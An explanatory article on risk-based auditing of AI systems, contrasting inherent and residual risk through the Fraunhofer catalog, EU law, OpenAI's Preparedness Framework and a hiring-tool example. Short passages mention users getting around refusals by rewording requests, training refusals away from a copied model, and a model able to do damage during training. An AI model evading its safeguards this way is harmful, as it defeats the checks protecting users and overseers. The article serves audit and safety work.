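# Risk-based auditing of AI systems: rating risk before mitigations and showing that the remaining risk is acceptable

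## What is a risk-based audit of an AI system?

In a risk-based audit of an AI system, the auditor spends the most effort where the system could do the most harm. The auditor first estimates how much of each kind of harm, such as unfair treatment or leaked personal data, the system could cause if nobody did anything to prevent it. Where the risk is low, the auditor looks no further. For the other kinds of harm, the auditor studies what the developer has done to prevent them and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For example, both banks that use software to decide on loans and the people who apply for those loans have reason to want such a judgement.

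### Who audits, and on whose behalf

The International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2020), defines an audit in ISO/IEC 17000 as gathering relevant information about something and evaluating it objectively to find out how far it meets stated requirements. Someone has to set those requirements beforehand, but for many properties of AI systems, nobody has agreed on any yet. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on auditing whole AI systems, found that fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. A risk-based audit therefore begins by setting requirements for the particular system, then checks the system against them.

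In a self-assessment, the organisation that built or runs the system checks it. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), companies commission these assessments to control the quality of code, data and models before release, to comply with outside regulations, and to protect their reputation. If an outside consultant carries out an internal audit under the company's control, ISO still classes it as the company's own activity. A company that is satisfied with the result can issue a declaration, a statement on its own authority that the system meets the requirements.

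Customers also audit AI systems. A bank that buys a scoring model may want to inspect it, or pay someone else to do so, before relying on it.

In an external audit, a person or body outside the developer examines the developer's claims and gives a conclusion. In ISO's sense, the audit is third-party only if the auditor is also independent of the provider and has no interest in the system as a user. Certification is such a body's written confirmation that the requirements are met, but it is not a legal guarantee. ISO writes standards but doesn't issue certificates, according to its *conformity assessment* page.

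Developers often commission and pay for external audits themselves, so that buyers, investors and insurers will believe claims they cannot check. In other cases the law requires an audit. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable models. They argue that companies "grading their own homework" have a poor record in other industries, and that publishing more information would not be enough, because many of the relevant details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes a trade-off between internal auditors, who may have a conflict of interest, and external auditors, who may not get the data they need.

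Readers also can't tell much from the label "external audit" about what the auditor examined. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared the published safety commitments of several leading developers. Anthropic had committed to a third-party review about once a year, but that review would cover only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its safeguards worked.

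### Inherent risk, mitigation and residual risk

For a garden pool at a house with small children, the inherent risk is the risk that a child falls in and drowns, estimated as if the pool had no fence or cover. A fence with a locked gate makes a fall less likely, and an adult within earshot who knows how to resuscitate a child makes a fall less likely to be fatal. Both are mitigations (auditors also say "controls"), which are technical or organisational measures that make a harm less likely or less severe. The residual risk is the risk that remains with these mitigations in place, for example because someone may prop the gate open.

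Automated credit lending has the same structure. Suppose a bank trains a model on its past lending decisions and uses it to accept or reject applications. If loan officers rejected some group of people more often than its finances justified, the model can learn that pattern and apply it to every new applicant. This is the inherent risk, and it affects applicants first, but also the bank's reputation. To mitigate it, the bank can check the old decisions for bias, give some records more weight in training, compare the model's decisions across groups, and keep monitoring them once the system is live. Some risk remains after these mitigations, because approval rates may still differ a little between groups, the bank may have overlooked a group in its tests, and next year's applicants may not resemble last year's.

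Auditors start with inherent risk because starting with residual risk would make their scrutiny of the developer's safeguards depend on the developer's own confidence in them.

### The sequence in six steps

The AI Assessment Catalog from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, is the fullest public procedure of this kind. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into a top-down phase, from risks to criteria, and a bottom-up phase, from evidence to a verdict. The steps below break the procedure down further, using the loan system as the example.

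1. **Describe the system and its boundary.** The developer writes a short profile: what the system does, what goes in and comes out, where people intend to use it and where they should not, how far humans supervise it, and whether it keeps learning in use. The object of the audit is the model together with the software around it, in one particular use. For pedestrian detection in a self-driving car, the software that checks the detector's outputs for consistency lies inside the boundary, while the route planner lies outside. For the loan system, the rule that turns a score into a yes or no surely belongs inside.

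2. **Rate each dimension.** A dimension is one respect in which a system can be untrustworthy, such as fairness. Each one gets a protection requirement of low, medium or high, according to the damage that a malfunction or a breach could cause. Automated credit lending is one of the catalog's own examples of a high rating for fairness.

3. **Skip or examine.** A low rating ends the matter for that dimension. With a medium or high rating, the auditor goes through the dimension's risk areas, which are subdivisions that need separate examination. Reliability is the exception, because it can never get a low rating. If it did not matter whether the system worked, Poretschkin and colleagues reason, one could replace it with a generator of random outputs.

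4. **Set objectives and criteria.** An objective describes the circumstances in which the residual risk would be acceptable. For the loan system it might be that no group suffers an unjustified disadvantage. A criterion turns the objective into a test, with a target value where possible, for instance a maximum gap in approval rates between men and women. The choice of metric is a real decision here, since the catalog lists nineteen definitions of fairness, and some of them can conflict.

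5. **Show that the measures meet the criteria.** The developer documents its mitigations in four places: the data, the AI component (the model with its pre- and post-processing), the surrounding software, and day-to-day operation. The evidence consists of written explanations, test reports and descriptions of processes. Together they form the safeguarding argument, the reasoned case that the risks have come down to an acceptable level.

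6. **Judge what remains.** The auditor records every criterion that the system misses or meets only in part. A miss does not automatically mean failure. The auditor weighs the gaps for each dimension and then across all of them, because a fix in one place can do damage in another. Publishing more about how a model works, for example, can help an attacker. Poretschkin and colleagues would let a gap stand if it is within reasonable limits and the developer can plausibly show that a trade-off makes it unavoidable.

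The developer can write most of the documentation, and an expert then evaluates whether it is plausible, complete and appropriate. An assessor can also run their own tests instead of relying on the developer's results. This gives the audit a higher assurance level, meaning its conclusion deserves more confidence.

### Why the effort follows the risk

A single checklist for every AI system would be simpler than a risk-based audit. Two auditors using the same list should reach similar results, and a developer would find it harder to argue for skipping an item.

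The right requirement for an AI system depends on its use. In machine translation, for example, the BLEU score compares a machine's translation with a human's on a scale from 0 to 100. Poretschkin and colleagues cite a German standardisation roadmap that recommends a score of at least 35 for social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters. A checklist that set one minimum score for both would be too lax for the letters or needlessly strict for the posts. Sometimes a whole dimension, such as fairness, hardly applies. Poretschkin's *How can the trustworthiness and transparency of AI systems be guaranteed?* contrasts software that predicts when a machine will need maintenance, which is unlikely to discriminate against anyone, with software that helps assess creditworthiness, where fairness is crucial.

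Testing is also expensive, more so for AI than for ordinary software. Engineers can usually test the parts of a conventional program separately and combine the results. A neural network, as Poretschkin explains, mostly has to be tested as a whole, and when the range of possible inputs is practically unlimited, it is hard to know how much of it the tests have covered. Since it is impossible to test everything, potential harm is a sensible basis for choosing what to test.

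A risk-based audit depends heavily on its early judgements, because a dimension that wrongly gets a low rating is left out of the audit. The catalog also contains no general minimum values. Poretschkin and colleagues left them out deliberately so that one procedure could serve very different applications. They instead require a written justification for each metric and target range, so the audit also depends heavily on who writes and who reads those justifications.

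### From IT security to the Fraunhofer catalog

The approach is older than AI auditing. Poretschkin and colleagues trace it to IT security and to functional safety, the engineering discipline concerned with keeping malfunctions from injuring people. In both fields, a general demand, such as resisting manipulation or failing harmlessly, leads to very different technical requirements for different systems. The catalog takes its protection requirement from IT-Grundschutz, the baseline security scheme of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. It also follows the Common Criteria, a scheme for testing the security of IT products, in analysing the risks of the specific product before setting objectives. Financial auditors use a similar approach, with a formula that links the amount of testing to the risk of a misstatement.

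Engineers in the older fields can map threats and countermeasures fairly completely, but AI's applications are too varied and its techniques change too fast for that. The catalog's lists of risks and measures are therefore open-ended, and developers and assessors also have to look for risks that are not listed.

Fraunhofer IAIS published the German edition in July 2021 and the English translation in January 2023. The economics ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia supported the work, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *AI Assessment Catalog* page. Expert groups had by then produced plenty of principles for trustworthy AI, but developers could do little with a principle such as "be fair" until someone turned it into a test for a given product. The catalog offers developers a guide to building and documenting a system, and offers auditors a structure for examining one. Its six dimensions are an adaptation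 of the requirements that the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI set out in 2019:

- Fairness: the system does not put people at an unjustified disadvantage.
- Autonomy and control: humans and the system divide tasks sensibly, and users have the information and freedom to make their own decisions.
- Transparency: users and experts can understand how the system works and, where necessary, reproduce and explain its results.
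- Reliability: the outputs are correct on normal inputs, stay stable when inputs change slightly, and come with a realistic estimate of uncertainty.
- Safety and security: malfunctions do not hurt people or property, and attackers cannot manipulate the system or shut it down.
- Data protection: the system exposes neither personal data nor trade secrets.

The catalog covers only risks that machine learning creates or makes worse, so it excludes code quality and hardware security. It generally assumes that an application contains one AI component. An auditor can examine several components separately, but the catalog has no method for assessing how they interact, which is a serious gap for any product that chains several models together. Fraunhofer's later *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) applies the same two phases to applications built on large general-purpose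 models.

### A high-risk system is not the same as a high rating

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, also sorts AI by risk, but its vocabulary is easy to confuse with the catalog's. Under the Act, "high-risk" describes a whole system, which can qualify in two ways. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain that a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety rules, or a safety component of one. A system is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, according to IDPC's *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority. The list includes evaluating people's creditworthiness, although McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* notes an exception for fraud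 detection.

The catalog rates each dimension of a system separately, and these ratings determine where an auditor looks. They need not match the system's legal category, which determines the provider's duties. Software that predicts machine failures gets a low rating for fairness, but it may still be a safety component, and so legally high-risk, if its purpose is to keep a dangerous machine from injuring workers. Conversely, a bank's fraud detection system is not covered by the creditworthiness entry in Annex III, but it gets at least a medium rating for fairness because its output concerns individual people.

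A high-risk AI system does not always need an outside auditor. The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment, the legal procedure for showing that a product meets the law's requirements. For some products, EU safety law lets manufacturers carry out this assessment themselves if they apply official technical standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, keeps that option for products containing high-risk AI, provided the manufacturer also applies standards or common specifications covering all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those standards are late, which is one reason lawmakers gave for the amendments. The rules for Annex III systems, which include credit scoring, now apply only from 2 December 2027, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

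## What does "before mitigations" mean?

To rate inherent risk, an assessor has to imagine the system without its mitigations, and people disagree about how much to leave out. Suppose a government agency uses a model trained on its past appointments to rank the applicants for each vacancy, and a recruiter reviews the ranking before inviting anyone to an interview. The vendor has checked the model for bias. The agency also has a recruitment policy and a complaints procedure, both older than the tool, and anti-discrimination law applies to all its hiring. The assessor could leave out only the vendor's bias checks, or the recruiter's review as well, or all the safeguards, including the law. The tool's inherent risk rating may depend on that choice.

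### Three baselines for one hiring tool

The most common definition of inherent risk is the risk with no controls at all. For the hiring tool, this means assuming that its rankings lead directly to rejections, nobody has checked the old appointments for bias, and rejected applicants have nowhere to complain. If the agency used to favour some group, the model would almost certainly go on favouring it. Unfair treatment would therefore get a high rating, but so would nearly everything else, since anyone could read the applications if there were no passwords, and the rankings might be little better than chance without testing. When every dimension is rated high, an auditor can't use the ratings to decide where to look first.

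Australia's government uses a milder baseline. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Inherent risk assessment*, guidance for one part of the government's AI impact assessment tool, defines inherent risk as the risk under standard operating conditions, with only "existing baseline or standard controls" in place. For each category of risk, officials rate how likely the harm is and how serious it would be, then look up the combination in a matrix. They have to consider system failure and misuse as well as the intended use. If they are unsure or disagree, they choose the higher rating.

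On this baseline, the assessor counts the agency's recruitment policy and complaints procedure, but not the bias checks that the vendor added for this tool. The model may still have learned the old pattern, but a recruiter who knows the policy should catch some of the worst rankings, and applicants can complain about others. The assessor might reasonably call unfair treatment possible instead of almost certain, and give the risk a medium rating.

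The highest rating in any category becomes the rating for the whole use case. If that rating is low and an official approves, the agency can stop after this short threshold assessment. A medium or high rating leads to the full assessment. But a low rating may rest on untested controls, and nobody has to test them afterward. For example, an agency gets credit for its recruitment policy even if its recruiters ignore it.

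Poretschkin and colleagues base the Fraunhofer catalog's protection requirement only on possible damage, not on how likely it is. They name staff recruitment as one use in which AI may treat people unfairly. An unfair ranking can keep someone from getting a job, and even if a recruiter catches most unfair rankings, the ones that remain are just as serious. The hiring tool would therefore probably get a high rating for fairness.

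| Baseline | Controls that count | Likelihood of unfair treatment | Plausible rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | None | Almost certain | High, as for nearly every dimension |
| Ordinary existing controls | Recruitment policy, recruiter, complaints procedure | Possible | Medium |
| Possible damage alone | None that only affect likelihood | Not estimated | High |

Now suppose the recruiter has always read every application in full, and still does before looking at the ranking. With ordinary controls as the baseline, the assessor might lower the rating for unfair treatment to low. If the other categories are also low, the assessment ends there. Under the other two baselines, the rating for unfair treatment stays high.

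An assessor who rates only the damage doesn't have to estimate how often the model would discriminate without safeguards, which is the hardest thing to guess. This creates extra work, because a serious but far-fetched harm gets the same rating as a serious and common one. The assessor also still has to decide whether to count some controls, such as a complaints procedure, because the damage is smaller if a rejected applicant can get the decision reversed within a week.

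### The recruiter and the refusal

There is a good case for treating the recruiter as part of the system, because the tool produces only a ranking and somebody has to turn it into invitations. A version that rejects people automatically would be a different product, which the agency never planned to use. But the agency also relies on the recruiter to catch the model's mistakes, and the recruiter can fail to do so even if the software hasn't changed. If 400 people apply and the recruiter reads only the top 20 applications, the tool has in effect rejected the other 380 people.

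The sensible solution is to separate the recruiter's two roles. Choosing whom to invite is part of the system's description, while catching errors is a mitigation that the agency should have to show works, for instance with records of how often the recruiter departs from the ranking and whether those departures correct mistakes. The assessor would then rate inherent risk as if the recruiter accepted every ranking.

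Under the Australian baseline, the answer instead depends on the agency's history. A recruiter who reviewed applications before the tool arrived is an existing control, but one the agency hires to supervise the tool is a new control, so the rating could differ even if the person and the work were the same.

It is harder to classify a language model's trained refusals as either a mitigation or a property of the model. Developers train these models to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with making a weapon. The refusals come from the same network as the model's other answers, so there is no separate part to switch off, and a developer may never sell a version without them. Still, it makes sense to count them as a mitigation, because they can fail while the dangerous ability remains. Users can sometimes get around a refusal by rewording the request (a "jailbreak"), and anyone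 who has a copy of the model can train the refusals away.

### How OpenAI changed its tests

OpenAI at first planned to rate each model's risk both before and after mitigations. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI's first procedure for catastrophic risks, called for staff to run the same tests on versions of a model with and without safety mitigations, and to show both results on a scorecard. Each version would be rated low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. The rating before mitigations was meant to cover the "worst known case", including versions that staff had trained further for a particular kind of misuse. In a hypothetical example, the persuasion rating fell from medium to low because mitigations made the model's writing no more persuasive than a low-quality article.

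If a model scored high before mitigation, OpenAI had to tighten security, since someone who stole the model could get around its safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its score after mitigation was medium or below, and develop it further only if that score was high or below.

Running the same test before and after mitigations is a poor way to measure many of them. OpenAI listed restricting access to trusted users as one possible mitigation, but a test of the model's abilities can't detect it, because the model gives the same answers whoever is allowed to use it. Conversely, a model that refuses the test questions gets a low score and looks incapable, although a user with a good jailbreak might still get full answers.

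The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) drops the method, which its change log calls "flawed". Staff now measure the model's abilities first, using a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons, which they may have to make separately. They also use the most capable settings and the best available software for letting the model use tools. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because people may later find better ways to draw out the model's abilities. The framework keeps two thresholds, High and Critical, and removes the low and medium levels because they had played no part in practice.

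OpenAI now lists refusal training as a possible safeguard, along with monitoring users and checking their identities. Each safeguard needs its own evidence, which for refusals might be the results of experts' attempts to break them. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), Capabilities Reports replaced the scorecard, and separate Safeguards Reports cover the protections. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads both and assesses the residual risk. OpenAI therefore still distinguishes risk before and after mitigation, but no longer tries to measure both with one test.

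Other developers also test models without refusals. Anthropic tested several "helpful-only" snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6, which lacked its safeguards and harmlessness training. When a model refuses a question, the tester learns that the refusal worked for that wording, but not what an attacker would get by getting past it.

When OpenAI rates risk before mitigations, it assumes that its own protections, such as the model's refusals, are absent but that outside controls remain. For biological and chemical weapons, its High threshold is meaningful help to a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021. The novice still has to get materials and avoid the police.

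The second version was still in use in autumn 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, had promised to develop the framework further after early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI released Astra in September, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating under the existing framework. The company now also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU rules. OpenAI reports there that it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it couldn't rule this out, much as Australian officials choose the higher rating when in doubt.

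The Astra case also shows that "before mitigations" can be an actual period in a model's development. A model can do damage inside the company during training, when safeguards for the public product, such as blocking users' accounts, do not help. In 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research environments and extended its monitoring.

### High risk "in the absence of measures"

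The same ambiguity has legal consequences in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Before a risky use of personal data, the "controller" (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data) must carry out a data protection impact assessment. Under Article 36, it must then consult the data protection authority if the assessment indicates a high risk "in the absence of measures taken by the controller to mitigate the risk".

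Read literally, this refers to inherent risk. Suppose an employer in the EU finds that a hiring tool would pose a high risk without safeguards and a low risk with them. The employer would still have to consult the authority, which has up to eight weeks to respond and can extend that by six more. Article 35 requires an impact assessment only where a high risk is likely, so on this reading almost every assessment would end with a consultation.

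Recital 84, in the regulation's explanatory preamble, points to residual risk instead. It calls for consultation when the controller cannot mitigate a high risk by appropriate measures, given the available technology and the cost. The EU's data protection authorities adopted this reading in joint 2017 guidelines, so the employer in the example would not need to consult anyone.

The literal reading has the advantage that authorities would hear about every project that becomes dangerous when its safeguards fail, but they would also hear about many projects with good safeguards. The residual reading is more workable, but it makes the duty to consult depend on the organisation's own opinion of its safeguards. An auditor who finds "high risk" in an impact assessment should check whether its writer meant the risk before or after safeguards.

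### Is inherent risk arbitrary?

Jack Jones, who created FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a method for quantifying risk, has long criticised the usual definition of inherent risk. The FAIR Institute's *Using the FAIR Model to Measure Inherent Risk* gives the example of a financial firm that considers its cash management inherently riskier than its staff cafeteria. With no controls, the cafeteria would have no food hygiene and no checks on whom it hired as a cook, and people could die. Almost any activity is high-risk by that definition. When Jones asks people to describe their "no controls" state, they always leave some controls in, so the rating depends on which controls they forgot to remove. Paladin Risk's *The Inherent Risk Fallacy* goes further and argues that the concept adds nothing to a risk assessment.

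Calculating residual risk from such a rating adds another problem. Some organisations subtract a score for their controls from the inherent risk score, so 8 minus 4 leaves 4. Others multiply, so controls that are 50% effective also turn an 8 into a 4. Neither calculation has a clear meaning, because the scores only rank risks. An 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad.

Jones instead defines inherent risk as the risk "when key controls fail". The analyst first estimates the current risk, with all controls working, and then repeats the analysis without the most important ones, removing them one at a time or in groups. For the hiring tool, the agency could compare how different groups fare now, how they would fare if the recruiter accepted every ranking, and how they would fare if the vendor's corrections were also removed. The differences would show which safeguard matters most.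 This method suits AI systems well because developers can often run the software with a safeguard switched off. Its drawback for a risk-based audit is that the controls must be studied before the auditor has decided what to examine.

Jones's later article, *A Solution for Measuring Inherent Risk*, accepts that the "no controls" definition is too well established to disappear and proposes a way to work with it. The analyst multiplies the worst possible loss by the probability of the event in the next twelve months. For ransomware, a company with no backups and no paper records would probably go out of business, so the loss is the value of the company. With no defences, an attack is practically certain, so the probability is 100%. Jones warns that many scenarios will produce the same loss, and suggests adding up the worst-case losses from an ordinary FAIR analysis instead. Either way, once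 the probability is 100%, only the damage distinguishes one risk from another, which is close to the Fraunhofer catalog's baseline.

The best argument for rating inherent risk is that it shows how much depends on the controls. Two hiring tools might both produce test results that differ only slightly between groups. One lists applications in order of arrival. The other uses a model that strongly favours one group, plus a correction that removes most of the effect. Their residual risk is about the same, so an auditor who looked only at residual risk would miss that a faulty update to the correction would make the second tool seriously unfair.

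Causal Capital's *Inherent vs residual exposure* (2012) also defends the concept, arguing that analysts can model how inherent and residual risk interact without asking staff to imagine every control failing at once. It adds that residual risk can be higher than inherent risk. With the hiring tool, that could happen if a prejudiced recruiter overruled fair rankings.

Jones accepts rough comparisons too. A database full of sensitive consumer information plainly has a higher inherent risk of a confidentiality breach than one with none. The objection is therefore strong against precise scores but much weaker against sorting risks into low, medium and high, as long as assessors write down which controls they assumed. The Digital Transformation Agency tells officials to document such assumptions for reviewers.

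### Can auditors keep the two ratings apart?

For decades, financial auditors have rated inherent risk, which is the risk that a company's accounts contain a significant error, before considering the company's internal controls. They also rate control risk, which is the risk that those controls fail to prevent or catch the error. The standard audit formula multiplies the two, and critics object that this treats them as independent.

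In 1993 the accounting researcher William Waller published a study of audit files from the firm KPMG Peat Marwick. The files held about 5,000 risk ratings from 215 audits, covering inventory, money owed by customers and money owed to suppliers. Auditors rated each "assertion" separately. An assertion is a claim implicit in an account, such as the claim that the customers' debts exist. The files also recorded whether the auditors then found an error above a tolerable size.

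Waller found no significant association between auditors' ratings of inherent risk and control risk. This is only weak evidence that they judged the two separately, because in most cases they set control risk at the maximum, probably to save time, and a rating that hardly varies can't show much association with anything.

The inherent risk ratings also predicted errors only weakly across all assertions, but considerably better for the most important assertion in each account. Auditors usually gave every assertion in an account the same rating, although error rates differed between assertions. They seem to have thought carefully about the most important one and filled in the rest mechanically. An assessor who has to complete a form for each of six dimensions of an AI system might well do the same.

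Researchers later tested whether auditors keep the two ratings separate, in an experiment summarised by the Journal of Accountancy. They gave 124 senior auditors and managers eight cases with varying risk factors and asked for both ratings, which this time rose and fell together. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because the same fact can be relevant to both. In another set of cases in the journal, aggressive management at the client could raise both the inherent risk and the control risk. Similarly, an agency that is careless about its old hiring data may also be careless about supervising its recruiters.

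Interviews and surveys provide more direct evidence that auditors mix inherent and control risk. Shailer, Wade and colleagues found that a third of the senior auditors they studied at large firms in Sydney, Kuala Lumpur and Auckland assessed the two jointly. In *Do auditors assess inherent risk as if there are no controls?*, Miller, Ramsay and Cipriano (2012) surveyed and interviewed a small sample of practising auditors, who appeared to assume that some controls were working when they rated inherent risk. This assumption contradicts the definition in auditing standards and could lead auditors to underestimate the risk of error and test too little.

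One sign of this was that some auditors might raise their overall estimate of the risk of error after discovering a weak control. If they had started by assuming there were no controls, learning about one could only have lowered the estimate or left it unchanged. The same check works for the hiring tool. If an assessor wants to raise the inherent risk rating on learning that the recruiter barely reads the applications, the original rating was already based on the assumption that the recruiter's review would reduce the risk.

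## How is the inherent risk of each dimension rated?

To rate a dimension with the Fraunhofer catalog, the assessor works out what damage a malfunction or breach could do and finds the matching row in a table. The tables describe low, medium and high protection requirements in words, usually with examples, though the reliability table has no low row. The assessor has to justify the chosen row in detail but doesn't add up points.

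Poretschkin and colleagues count injuries, damage to property, non-material harm such as discrimination, and indirect losses, such as money a company loses because of a scandal. The ratings for fairness and for autonomy and control depend on what happens to people, and the company's own losses hardly matter. Financial losses can, however, determine the ratings for reliability and for safety and security.

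### The fairness table

| Rating | What the system does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High | Controls access to essential services or activities, or makes decisions with far-reaching effects on personal rights | Granting visas, school and university admissions, automated credit lending, choosing a medical treatment |
| Medium | Produces output that relates to a person, even loosely, but is not sensitive and does not significantly affect their rights | Suggesting whom to tag in a photo, estimating age from a photo, speech recognition |
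| Low | Processes no personal data that reveals age, gender, sexual identity, religion, ideology, ethnic origin or disability, and plays no part in decisions about individuals | Personalised advertising, predicting machine failures |

Whether the risk is rated medium or high depends on how serious the consequences are for the person. For example, software that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime influences their sentences, so it can do far more harm than software that suggests names for a holiday photo, although both put people into categories.

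The medium row is broad. It includes speech recognition because such software can work worse for people with certain accents, even though it makes no decisions about them. A low rating requires both conditions in the bottom row, so a system that handles no sensitive data still doesn't qualify if a company uses its output to make decisions about individuals.

Personalised advertising is a strange example of a low rating, since it usually requires personal data and can affect people's opportunities. *Discrimination through Optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) found that Facebook delivered job and housing advertisements to audiences skewed by gender and race, even when the advertiser had chosen a broad audience. An assessor who followed the example instead of the definition would miss this risk.

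### The other five dimensions

**Autonomy and control.** The damage is that people become less able to understand their situation or to act. An app that identifies bird calls gets a low rating because it has little influence on either. A personalised news feed gets a medium rating because its influence may be strong, but only temporarily and at an acceptable risk. A system gets a high rating if its strong influence lasts a long time or carries an unacceptable risk, or if it limits what people can perceive or do. An example is software that alters a carer's voice so that patients with dementia think they are talking to a relative.

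Another high-rated example is a system that helps decide university admissions without the applicants' knowledge. The university could tell them, so this rating partly reflects a missing mitigation. The medium row has a similar problem, because the assessor has to judge a risk acceptable before examining it.

**Transparency.** A system gets a high rating if people couldn't use it safely without understanding its outputs, if making up for the lack of explanation would cost too much, or if that lack would break the law. An example is a medical diagnosis that nobody can trace. The rating is medium if the lack of explanation only means some lost time or money. For instance, if a social network's filter blocks an image without marking the offending part, the moderator needs longer to check it. Face recognition at a door gets a low rating because a guard can correct a mistake by looking at the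 person, and a list of facial features wouldn't help.

**Safety and security.** The rating is high if a malfunction or an attack could injure people or cause very high financial damage. It is medium if the worst outcome is high financial damage without direct injury, as when a warehouse system drops goods. It is low if the possible harm is smaller, as with software that composes music.

The catalog doesn't define these amounts in euros. Its scale for safety and security also differs from the one for reliability, where an error that causes at most "medium financial damage" is rated medium instead of low.

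**Data protection.** This rating depends on the data the system processes or stores. It is high if the data includes sensitive personal information, such as patient files or account details. It is also high if a leak would breach a contract with whoever licensed the data, or would severely damage the company's competitiveness. It is low only if the system handles no personal or licensed data and disclosing everything else, including the model's parameters, would do almost no harm.

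**Reliability.** The rating depends on the greatest damage that wrong outputs could cause if no human deliberately corrected them. It is high if they could cause injury or major financial damage, as in pedestrian detection for a self-driving car. It is medium for a route planner whose errors waste fuel and time.

### Why reliability is never low

Poretschkin and colleagues rule out a low rating for reliability because a random generator could replace a system whose errors didn't matter. They also argue that a system has to work to some extent before anyone can meaningfully assess its other dimensions. In their view, there is no need to audit an application whose reliability doesn't matter.

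The comparison with a random generator goes a little too far, because a system can be useful even if its errors are harmless. A bad tune from the music software harms nobody, but its users would still notice if it produced random notes.

The minimum rating is still sensible, because a system with harmless errors can do harm in other ways. For example, the music software might store recordings of its users' voices. Auditors would never look at those recordings if they could dismiss the whole application because wrong notes don't matter.

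Every audit therefore covers the five risk areas of reliability. The assessor examines whether the system gives correct outputs on ordinary inputs, copes with corrupted or manipulated ones, detects inputs it was never meant to handle, estimates its own uncertainty realistically, and stays reliable as conditions change.

### The worst damage sets the rating

BSI-Standard 200-2 (2017) describes the rating method of IT-Grundschutz, the German security scheme on which the catalog's ratings are modelled. An organisation rates how much protection its information needs, separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Staff consider six kinds of damage: breaches of law or contract, misuse of personal data, physical injury, interruption of the organisation's work, loss of reputation, and financial loss. The protection need is normal if the damage would be limited and manageable, high if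 it would be considerable, and very high if it could be catastrophic or threaten the organisation's existence.

The most serious damage determines the rating. If a leak would cost little money but seriously breach the law, the rating is based on the breach. Staff then apply this "maximum principle" to the computers and rooms used to handle the information. A server that runs both the canteen menu and the payroll gets the payroll's rating. If staff averaged the ratings instead, a few harmless applications could give a server a low rating even though it also runs a critical one.

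IT-Grundschutz allows a server's rating to be raised when many small losses on it add up (the cumulation effect). The server can also be rated lower than the application it serves if it handles only an unimportant part of that application, or if other servers can take over.

The Fraunhofer catalog applies the maximum rule within each dimension. For example, one kind of highly sensitive data is enough for a high data protection rating, even if the rest is harmless. The catalog keeps the dimensions' ratings separate, whereas the Australian government's tool gives the whole use case the highest rating from any category.

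The fairness table has nothing like the cumulation effect, so the number of people affected does not affect the rating. An admissions system for a school with 50 places gets the same high rating as a visa system that decides a million applications. The lowest rating in the catalog, "low", lets the assessor skip the dimension, whereas the lowest rating in IT-Grundschutz, "normal", still requires standard safeguards.

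### Two systems, six ratings each

Suppose a factory trains a model on vibration and temperature readings from its packaging machines to warn technicians when a machine is likely to break down. A breakdown stops production for a few hours but can't injure anyone. Suppose also that a bank uses software to accept or reject consumer loan applications, and no employee checks the decisions. An assessor could reasonably rate the two systems as follows, with the number of risk areas in brackets.

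| Dimension | Machine-failure predictor | Automated credit lender |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness (2) | Low: it processes machine data, and its warnings are not used to judge anyone. | High: it controls access to credit. |
| Autonomy and control (2) | Low: technicians can inspect the machine themselves and ignore the warning. | High: applicants cannot intervene in a decision that limits what they can do. |
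| Transparency (4) | Medium: technicians who don't know the reason for a warning need longer to find the fault. | High: EU data protection law entitles applicants to meaningful information about how such decisions work. |
| Reliability (5) | Medium: a missed fault costs a few hours of production. | High: wrong decisions can cause major financial damage to applicants or the bank. |
| Safety and security (3) | Low: a failure or an attack would cost no more than a few breakdowns. | Medium: nobody would be injured, but an attacker who manipulated approvals could cause high losses. |
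| Data protection (3) | Medium: the readings show competitors how busy the factory is and how often its machines fail. | High: loan applications contain account details. |
| **Risk areas to examine** | **12 of 19** | **19 of 19** |

With these ratings, the assessor can skip seven of the factory's risk areas, or just over a third of the total. That is a modest reduction for a system that can't hurt anyone, and it depends on judgments that could have gone either way. If only one part of the machine ever failed, technicians wouldn't need a reason for the warning. Transparency would then get a low rating, and the assessor would have eight risk areas to examine. If the machine were a press that could crush a worker's hand when it failed, and the factory had replaced its routine inspections with the software, reliability and safety would both get high ratings. The assessor would then have to examine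 15 risk areas.

Rating a dimension high instead of medium doesn't change these totals, because both ratings lead to the same risk areas. Poretschkin and colleagues say a high rating may call for special attention, and the assessor later considers the rating when judging the residual risk. But the catalog has no fixed set of extra tests for dimensions rated high. The choice between low and medium therefore affects the amount of work most.

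Counting risk areas still understates how much more work it takes to assess the bank's system than the factory's. For example, the factory learns within weeks whether a machine broke down, but an assessor testing the reliability of the bank's system may have to wait years to learn whether borrowers repaid their loans, and will never learn whether the applicants the bank rejected would have repaid.

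### Applications built on someone else's model

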